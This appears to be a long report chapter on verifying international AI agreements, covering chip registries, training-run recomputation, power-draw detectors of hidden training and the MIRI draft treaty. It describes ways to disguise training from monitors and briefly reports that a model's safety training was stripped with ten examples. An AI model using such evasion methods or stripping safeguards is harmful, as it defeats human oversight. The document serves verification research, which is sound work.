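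Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI ability, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was decades ago. If the compute needed falls tenfold every two years, the 29,000-chip run would need only 10,000 chips in about eleven months. After that, its data centre could be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the registry did, because a registered chip stays registered however small the limit becomes. Governments should therefore register chips early, while the hidden sites that matter are still large.

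Counting chips does not track models that have already been trained. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million models that anyone could download, and people can run small ones on a home computer. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He thinks restricting these models mostly pushes their users to places where nobody is watching. He still wants safeguards in the chips and an institution with a role like the IAEA's.

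Developers can also divide a training run between sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to them. If it can, a state could replace one hidden site of 29,000 chips with 29 sites of 1,000, each of which would look like a hotel in satellite images. The state would still have to get 29,000 chips that were not on the registry, so splitting the run would make it much harder to detect by satellite than by chip accounting.

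AI Frontiers adds that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes any limit on AI look arbitrary, but it should also make inspection easier. The loss of enough plutonium for one bomb can change a region's politics, so the IAEA has to look for very small losses. A country that hides 1 percent of its chips gains only roughly 1 percent more compute, so inspectors could tolerate errors that would be unacceptable with plutonium. AI Frontiers allows that this might not hold if a future breakthrough gave whoever reached it first a lasting advantage.

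The best argument for the comparison is that chips have a narrower supply chain than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and several have enriched it in secret. Nobody has secretly built a factory for frontier AI chips, which would need ASML's machines. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make even moderately advanced chips. AI Frontiers argues that compute still has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because smugglers evade export controls and Chinese companies will eventually catch up. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was supplying Huawei with 7-nanometre chips within a year of tighter American controls.

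This is a serious problem for export controls, which depend on China being unable to make its own chips, but less of one for a registry that China has joined. Inspectors could count chips at SMIC's plants as easily as at TSMC's. They would lose track of production only if more companies could make advanced chips than inspectors could watch, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect in the next few years.

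Critics also tend to overstate how much of the nuclear system came from physics. Governments chose both the 20 percent line for highly enriched uranium and the 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. According to the magazine Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the NPT in earnest in 1965, when American officials thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Bargaining over an AI limit would not make it less legitimate.

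The compute limit would need revising much more often, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts that would adjust it whenever a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less compute. That should keep the limit up to date, but a data centre that was too small to need inspection when it was built could need it two years later, even if the company had added no chips.

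## Checking what a data centre has trained

Inspectors could count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether the chips were serving a chatbot or training a banned model. The owner could show them by disclosing the code, data and weights, but the inspectors may answer to a rival government, which could use the visit to copy the model. Inspectors therefore need to find out what the chips have computed without learning much else.

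### Snapshots, transcripts and recomputation

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind announced in 2022.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights across many chips. Software built into each chip would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy its share of the weights to storage. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

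The chip would also compute a hash of each snapshot. The hash is a short string of digits that changes if even one weight changes. The chip would store it where the owner cannot alter it. The owner would keep the snapshot itself, so an inspector who reads the hash would learn nothing about the model.

The developer keeps a transcript of the training run. It contains the data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors choose some chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must identify the run that produced it and supply hashes of the transcript.

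The transcript could be false, so the inspectors recompute parts of it. They start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed after it, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. The match will be close but not exact, because chips introduce small random variations. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, but a sample of segments takes far less. The inspectors do this on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted, with no outside connection. They can use the same cluster to check whether the run used too much compute or included forbidden data.

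They would not have to inspect many chips. Suppose that an owner with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 29,000 of them for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A chip chosen at random has a 29 percent chance of being one of them. After 30 days it will have taken three snapshots on average, and there is a 95 percent chance that it has taken at least one. If inspectors check eight chips, their chance of finding evidence of the run is:

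1 − (1 − 0.29 × 0.95)^8 ≈ 92 percent

An owner could try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer, but the advantage would be partly offset because inspectors would have more chances to find them. For a slightly larger run spread over a year, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year among 100,000 chips would give a 90 percent chance of detection. Enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP across ten million chips of a more powerful type worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit thinks 232 inspectors could manage that, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

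These figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A snapshot from before a run crosses the limit does not show a violation, so inspectors need one from after that point. Governments could allow for this by halving the limit they enforce.

The scheme also assumes that inspectors have a complete registry of chips and that the chips run logging software their owners cannot disable unnoticed. Many chips already sold could not support such software. Above all, training transcripts must be very hard to fake, and Shavit left that as an open problem.

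A developer might falsely claim that a snapshot shows only the random weights that a run started with. The rules could easily prevent this by requiring every run to start with weights from a public random-number generator, so that inspectors can reproduce them. This would also stop a developer from declaring one long run as many short ones. It is harder to catch a developer who joins the records of two different runs, because there may be only one false segment among thousands, and a random sample would probably miss it.

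*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues, suggests running tests that need less computation on every segment. For example, the weights should not change abruptly, and memorisation should be strongest for the data used most recently. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments, and someone may still find a fake that passes all of them.

### Keeping the model secret

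Zero-knowledge proofs, a method from cryptography, appear to avoid all this. They let someone prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. A developer could prove that a training run followed the rules without showing anyone the data or the weights.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original computation, because each step has to be turned into algebra that someone else can check. In 2023 Shavit judged such methods too inefficient for frontier training, and in 2026 Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature options. Even if a proof took only 100 times as much computing as the run, the 29,000-chip run would need 2.9 million chips, more than OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025, for another 100 days. The proof would also cover only the run that the developer declared.

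A trusted cluster protects secrets more cheaply because it relies mostly on guards and walls. The inspectorate supplies and operates the machines. The owner controls the room around them, searches people as they leave and limits how much information the inspectors can take out, perhaps to a single yes or no.

The two sides would still have to agree on which chips to use. Inspectors need chips like the owner's to repeat a run closely, but those may come from a manufacturer that the inspectors suspect of helping the owner cheat. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that simulating an AI chip on other hardware costs around 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself. A more practical solution is for the developer to convert its code to run on chips the inspectors trust, and for the inspectors to accept a slightly looser match.

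### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how these methods might fit together. Inspectors have to establish that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle establish all four.

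| Layer | What it could reveal | Main cost or weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | False or missing records of what a chip ran | Insecure chips may need replacing | Partial versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
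| Physical sensors, with recomputation | Power use that the declared work does not explain | Possibly one sensor per chip, plus trusted clusters | Early tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Cheap, but staff may be loyal or afraid | Usable now |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what people say | Cheap, but some people lie well | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret orders and false declarations | Other countries may not trust the findings | In use |

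Security features in the chips would show most clearly what a data centre has trained. A chip can refuse to start unless its system software carries an approved signature, and that software can then sign a record of every job. But chip security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Some flaws are in the circuits themselves, where software updates cannot fix them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

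Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips. They can be separate devices built mainly for security, and inspectors can add them to existing servers. But at 100 gigabytes a second, the traffic from a single server would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a sample. The links between chips inside a server are even faster, and manufacturers would have to redesign them to make room for a tap. Nobody has worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

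*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording traffic at the edge of the data centre instead. A device would hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving, and the owner would later have to show that the declared work accounts for it. If someone sent out the weights of a secretly trained model, the records would not match the declared work, but a person could still carry the weights out on a disk.

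Physical sensors measure quantities such as power use, and inspectors compare the readings with what the declared work should have needed. Measurement error makes this difficult, as it does when accounting for material at a plutonium plant. A chip may run at under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the task and the skill of its programmers. The owner of a site like New Carlisle might declare 100 days of work for all its chips, assuming 40 percent of peak speed. If the owner has found a way to reach 50 percent, the work takes only 80 days, leaving 20 days in which the owner could secretly complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP.

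The remaining layers rely on people, and frontier projects employ many. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper 1,254. Under a whistleblower programme, companies would regularly send staff to an office that the inspectorate controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Staff could also read parts of their employer's declaration and say whether it matched their own work. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews, because governments could abuse them.

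If the security features in chips failed, taps and sensors could still measure what the chips were doing, though less precisely. If all the technology failed, people who knew about a violation might still report it. The layers also protect each other, because an owner who wants to defeat a chip's security needs specialists, who might report the attempt. There are few such specialists, and one expert estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers.

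But the six layers probably provide less protection than six independent ones would, because several share the same weaknesses. Taps and sensors would rely on trusted hardware and on software that can recognise a disguised program. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence would all be less effective if a government told only a few loyal people about a secret training run. The paper predicts that this group will shrink as AI takes over engineering work.

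### Telling training from inference

If a treaty limits training but allows inference, inspectors only have to know, for many purposes, whether a hall is training a model, and may not need the whole transcript. In training, thousands of chips typically compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve customers handle requests as they arrive, so they have no shared rhythm.

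In 2026, several research teams tested ways to check what a data centre has trained. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that chips already report about themselves to detect training. Their method was right about 98 percent of the time across nine types of processor, but it caught only 43 percent of the best-disguised training. A data centre's owner could also falsify the measurements, since they come from its own chips.

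In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by measuring the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 with a probe. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector prepared for evasion caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of these disguises, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The hardest to detect was a diluted form of light training that adjusts only a small set of extra weights. This matters less for a treaty on frontier runs, which have to adjust far more weights.

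Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that needed no examples of forbidden work. It learned what declared inference and idle time looked like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a very small model.

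If that false-alarm rate held across a large site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would still get about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at once, as would happen in a large training run.

Kimpson's detector also relied on a calibration recording that contained only normal work. When about 90 seconds of training got into the 28-minute recording, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would need to control the chips while they made the recording, which is harder than attaching a probe.

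A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be much easier to install than one on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter, which took at least two readings a second. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of eight ways to hide training, only varying the amount of work in each training step by extreme amounts worked well. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but inspectors who watched for a day still caught at least 87 percent of the runs.

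Hiding the training also made it less efficient. In small experiments, a developer who varied the steps this much needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. If this held at a larger scale, the 29,000-chip run would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips. This is encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one, and other computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

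Recognising training is easier than measuring how much took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how closely power readings can bound the amount of hidden computing, even if they reveal its type.

Governments could instead make large-scale training impractical in halls meant for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Sending text to customers needs little bandwidth, while chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabytes a second would take more than half an hour, whereas a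 training step normally takes about a second. The same connection could carry millions of words a second to customers. A single group of 128 H100s would need 62 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would need only minor changes. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such limits among its options. The main threat to this method is training that needs less communication, such as the runs start-ups have already spread across continents.

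### The problem of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task such as writing a program, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing. Power readings from a hall doing this would therefore look like those from a hall serving customers, with occasional bursts of training. Limiting bandwidth would not solve this either, because many small groups of chips could generate attempts for months and send them as ordinary text to a smaller hall that updated the model.

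Transcripts also become harder to check. Developers can't commit to their training data before they start, which is one defence against fakes, because here the model produces the data as it learns. Checking that the developer put the data in random order fails for the same reason. Baker and colleagues conclude that telling training from inference is too crude for most of the rules they consider, partly because models may generate more and more of their own training data.

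The best remedy may be to check inference as well. The owner would record a model's inputs and outputs, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on a trusted cluster. If the developer used any of the output text for training, inspectors could then count the computing used to generate it towards the training run's limit.

Rerunning inference works only if the same model gives the same answer twice. Normally it may not, because the software makes random choices and chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues list six such causes and find a fairly simple remedy for each, such as recording the random choices and using whole numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses the same problem. Storing the text a model produces would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of producing it, but the text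 would include customers' private conversations, so the owner might keep it for only a few days.

This would show which model wrote a text, but not what happened to it afterwards. Inspectors would still have to trace the text into the training data, or rely on staff to tell them that supposed customer traffic was really training material.

### One run from announcement to clearance

Suppose a treaty allows training runs of 10^26 FLOP if inspectors can check them. A company with 100,000 H100s at one site announces such a run, using 29,000 of the chips for 100 days.

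Before the run begins, the company declares which chips it will use and how much computing it expects to do. It gives the inspectorate hashes of its code, its settings and its training data in the order it will be used, so that inspectors would notice any later change. Inspectors check a sample of the chips against the registry, attach power meters and record the site's ordinary work. They also set up a trusted cluster of 300 H100s nearby.

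During the run, the company saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes and sends its hash to the inspectorate at once. Each day, the inspectors choose one segment at random from those already finished and recompute it:

- 100 days × 96 checkpoints a day = 9,600 segments
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 9,600 segments ≈ 300 chip-days for each segment

The cluster can therefore recompute one segment a day, or 100 by the end, using about 1 percent as much computing as the run. If 5 percent of the segments were false, the inspectors would have a better than 99 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If 1 percent were false, the chance would fall to 63 percent. To catch smaller fakes, they would need to run the tests that take less computing on every segment. The company would also have to store 9,600 checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

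Meanwhile, the other 71,000 chips have 7.1 million chip-days available. The company says they are serving customers, and inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded answers to check. A second training run of the same size would use about 41 percent of that time, so even fairly rough power measurements should reveal it. At a site with 700,000 chips, it would use only about 4 percent, which measurement error could easily hide.

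When the training run ends, the company loads the finished model and the full transcript into the trusted cluster. Software there compares them with the hashes, adds up the computation used, searches the data for forbidden material and tests the model. Inspectors interview some of the engineers. If everything agrees, the inspectorate clears the model for release.

If something does not match, Baker and colleagues recommend escalating gradually. The inspectors could ask for an explanation, recompute more segments, and then ask for more than a yes-or-no answer. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off its chips while they investigate.

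Clearance would mean that the company very probably trained the model as it said, but not that the model was safe. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, and inspectors might correctly run a test that misses the danger.

The timetable also depends on how fast the company trains. New Carlisle would need about four days for the same run, and in that time this cluster would recompute only four segments. For sites of that size, inspectors would need far more chips of their own, or the company would have to hold the model back until the inspectors finished.

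### What is ready, and who disagrees

A government that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on people and access where the technology is missing. Scher and Thiergart argue that this would often work. Inspectors who can enter a building can count the chips, install cameras and check where the cables go, even if no chip can yet report on itself. Temporary access to the code would also make it much easier to recognise later what the chips were doing. Companies could start publishing hashes of their training transcripts now, and governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews. Where inspectors could not tell what the chips in a hall were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off.

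This approach is politically difficult because each substitute gives foreign officials more access to a building full of trade secrets. States have turned away inspectors who asked for much less access.

Some technical measures might be ready within one to three years. Scher and Thiergart describe a small guard processor that sits beside an AI chip, in a case designed to resist tampering, and compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Trusted clusters and simple sensors also seem possible on that timescale, since they mostly combine existing equipment. Mass-producing the sensors would be harder, because accurate accounting might need one for every chip, and owners have millions.

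Ansari is more sceptical of guard processors, which he lists among the ideas that still need research. He notes that nobody has published how much they would slow a chip down, and he objects that relying on one guard creates a single point of failure. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could access them through the chip's software. In April 2026 Ansari complained that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues have since provided some figures, though only for one chip and a simulated data centre.

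The two views are closer than they look. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research, and their two-year estimate is for a tested design, not for millions of installed devices. Ansari's longer estimates are mostly for new chips and include the years owners would take to buy them. Baker and colleagues give no overall date, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

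A lack of money has been one reason for the slow start. Baker and colleagues found that funders had granted $4.1 million for work on guard processors in 2024 and expected to give another $2–10 million for this and related hardware in 2025. Either sum would buy at most several hundred H100s. More money and AI coding tools could speed up the software, but the devices would still need testing against skilled attackers. Ansari's main worry is that chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries before the hardware is ready, so that a treaty could no longer require it of every manufacturer.

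## Draft AI treaties with an inspectorate

A treaty would have to specify which training runs it forbids, who sends the inspectors and what happens to a country that cheats. The most detailed attempt so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, because they think its developers could lose control of it and everyone could die. The restrictions would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

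Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. But a looser treaty would need most of the same parts, so the draft is useful even to someone who thinks the danger is smaller.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
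- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP needs permission first.

The limit for new models is 1 percent of California's threshold, the same as in the MAGIC proposal. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and the treaty would let their owners keep using them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the numbers guesses that need further study, but the 2026 conference version of the MIRI paper kept the main limits.

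To get permission for a training run, a developer would hand over all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese on-site inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing. A French company training a medium-sized model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, unless the inspectorate had exempted that kind of work, as it could for medical technology or self-driving cars. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

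### Registering every cluster above 16 chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the inspectorate's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so nobody could report a stolen chip as scrap.

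Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that small is slow. Using fast, low-precision arithmetic, 16 chips would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours to break the ban, so occasional visits would be useless there. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of declared sites and for switching off the chips if inspectors cannot tell what they are doing.

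Inspectors would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, and those of 100 by about day 100. The timetable puts the registration of 16-chip clusters in the second year, but the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for it. If the timetable is right, most governments would be in breach of the treaty by the fifth month.

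The inspectorate would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could not normally sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

### Limits on research

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An office in the inspectorate would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a single application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

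Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work.

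### Who decides and who inspects

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could act only if all its members agreed, and either country could veto the decisions of the inspectorate, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. In an emergency, the head of the inspectorate could tighten the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments but would have no vote on them.

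Scher and colleagues say the council is modelled on the Board of Governors, which they attribute to the NPT but which belongs to the IAEA. The resemblance is slight. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council even though Russia and China voted against doing so. The proposed council could not have done this, because it needs unanimity.

The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect. The NPT exempts five nuclear powers from inspection, but the draft would make both the United States and China open their data centres, though inspectors could use less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites. American and Chinese officials would do much of the inspecting, and the inspectorate would have to pass everything it learned to both governments.

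A country that suspected a hidden data centre could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The council's approval would have to be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the inspected state has no vote. The change would protect the two countries most able to build superintelligence in secret, and a future negotiator should probably restore the convention's rule.

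### Penalties and withdrawal

If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres.

Any member could also take such action without asking the council if it had credible evidence that someone, whether a member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. It should try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless time was short. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could therefore launch an air strike on a Chinese data centre without a vote, even though a formal finding against China would need China's vote.

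A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues were thinking of North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its nuclear programme. A government that had decided to build superintelligence might refuse to hand anything over, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

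### The staged start

The full agreement comes fourth in a sequence of six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. In the second stage they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods on each other.

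After the agreement took effect, the world would work on making superintelligence safe and, in the last stage, build it. Scher and colleagues give no dates and call this one possible path, not a recommendation. The staged plan is still better than a treaty adopted all at once, because the first two stages would be useful even if governments never reached the fourth.

### Where the clauses come from

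Scher and colleagues list precedents for almost every article:

| Clause in the draft | Main precedent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs | The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | Inspectors must approve medium-sized runs below the cap |
| Register of chips and sites | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and START I, which made states declare their warships and missiles | Private companies own most of what governments must declare |
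| Monitoring of chip factories | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Monitoring would start inside the plant, during manufacture |
| Cameras and sensors in data centres | IAEA safeguards | Inspectors must also work out what the chips are computing |
| Ban on interfering with satellites and other national technical means | The 1972 treaty on missile defences | It would apply to many countries |
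| Challenge inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention | The United States and China can block them |
| Interviews with researchers | The IAEA's Additional Protocol | Inspectors look for forbidden ideas, not for material |
| Benefits for members and regular reviews | The NPT | Reviews come every three years, not every five |

The bargain in these drafts, in which members accept inspection and may then use the technology, comes from the NPT. Many of the methods for checking compliance come from treaties between Washington and Moscow. Thirty American inspectors, for instance, lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

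Some of these models have since collapsed. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that New START, the last limit on American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that published the paper, thinks the old approach is unlikely to work now that China is becoming a third nuclear peer. These treaties ended mainly because relations between the parties broke down, so they are still good evidence that the inspection methods work, but not that an agreement would last.

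### An inspectorate designed from the historical record

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, starts from data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, rather than from a draft text. Treaties between two states use inspectors from the parties themselves 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. Mutual inspections are manageable for two governments but would be hard to coordinate among a hundred, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

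Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as strong historical support for an AI inspectorate. The support is weaker than that, because slightly more than half of the multilateral treaties had no institutional inspectors, as with the Antarctic Treaty. The data also record what states agreed to, which may not be what worked.

A second analysis of the same database points towards a bilateral core. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored 58.69, the 2015 Iran deal 48.82 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.35. The rankings depend on their choice to give more weight to deep access and a large number of mechanisms. They found that multilateral treaties have weaker verification than bilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons, and that Washington and Moscow accepted strict rules because both had the same reason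 to demand them. The Iran deal does not fit this explanation, because Iran was in a much weaker position and accepted strict inspection in return for sanctions relief.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with three layers:

- A global monitoring network would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services and whatever measurements companies volunteered.
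- Inspectors would visit sites when the network showed something odd or a member asked, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation.

The first layer resembles the 337 facilities that monitor the world for nuclear tests. Governments rarely demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful ally, and the MIRI draft makes this problem worse. With the automatic trigger, the readings alone could start an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block it in advance.

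But someone would have to decide which readings are odd enough to trigger an inspection. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulated test of building power meters, the detector gave a false alarm for 1 percent of five-minute recordings. At 288 recordings a day, a single site would produce about three false alarms a day. A thousand sites would produce almost 3,000 a day, roughly as many as the inspections and other field checks the IAEA carries out in a year. The trigger would therefore have to require many alarms over hours or days, and the governments negotiating it would know that a higher threshold makes cheating easier. They would then argue over where to set the threshold rather than over individual accusations, so the dispute would at least not be about any particular country.

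### Paying the inspectors

The OPCW employs about 100 inspectors. Shavit estimated that enforcing a worldwide limit on AI training would take 232. Paying them $130,000 a year, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for today's international inspectors, would cost about $30 million a year. Paying them as much as senior engineers at frontier AI companies, who earn $500,000 to $3 million, would cost between $116 million and about $700 million a year. The upper figure is more than the IAEA's whole budget.

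Most inspectors could be technicians, since counting chips, checking seals and tracing cables does not require a frontier engineer. The inspectorate would also need a smaller group able to recognise a disguised training run or judge a model's abilities, and it would probably have to exempt them from the usual international pay scale. It should avoid the OPCW's rule that staff leave after seven years, because the OPCW already loses experienced people that way. An AI inspector who left would probably join a company, and would know well what inspectors miss.

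### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept and how much spying it would risk. Neither number came from the science, as Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative*. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

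The MIRI draft sets a limit of 20 challenge inspections, which would be almost useless for searching for hidden sites. If a country had 500 buildings that might hold a secret data centre, 20 random visits would have a 4 percent chance of including the right one. The inspections can work only if intelligence agencies or whistleblowers have already identified a particular building. The limit is the same for every country, although the United States has far more places to check than most.

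Daley expects disputes over AI inspections to escalate. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see. Opponents of the treaty can then use the remaining doubts to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better AI could speed up this cycle, because a rival could use it to infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking power data, including data stored years earlier. Opponents of a nuclear test ban used a similar tactic during the Cold War. They pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and they treated this difficult trick as proof that no ban was verifiable.

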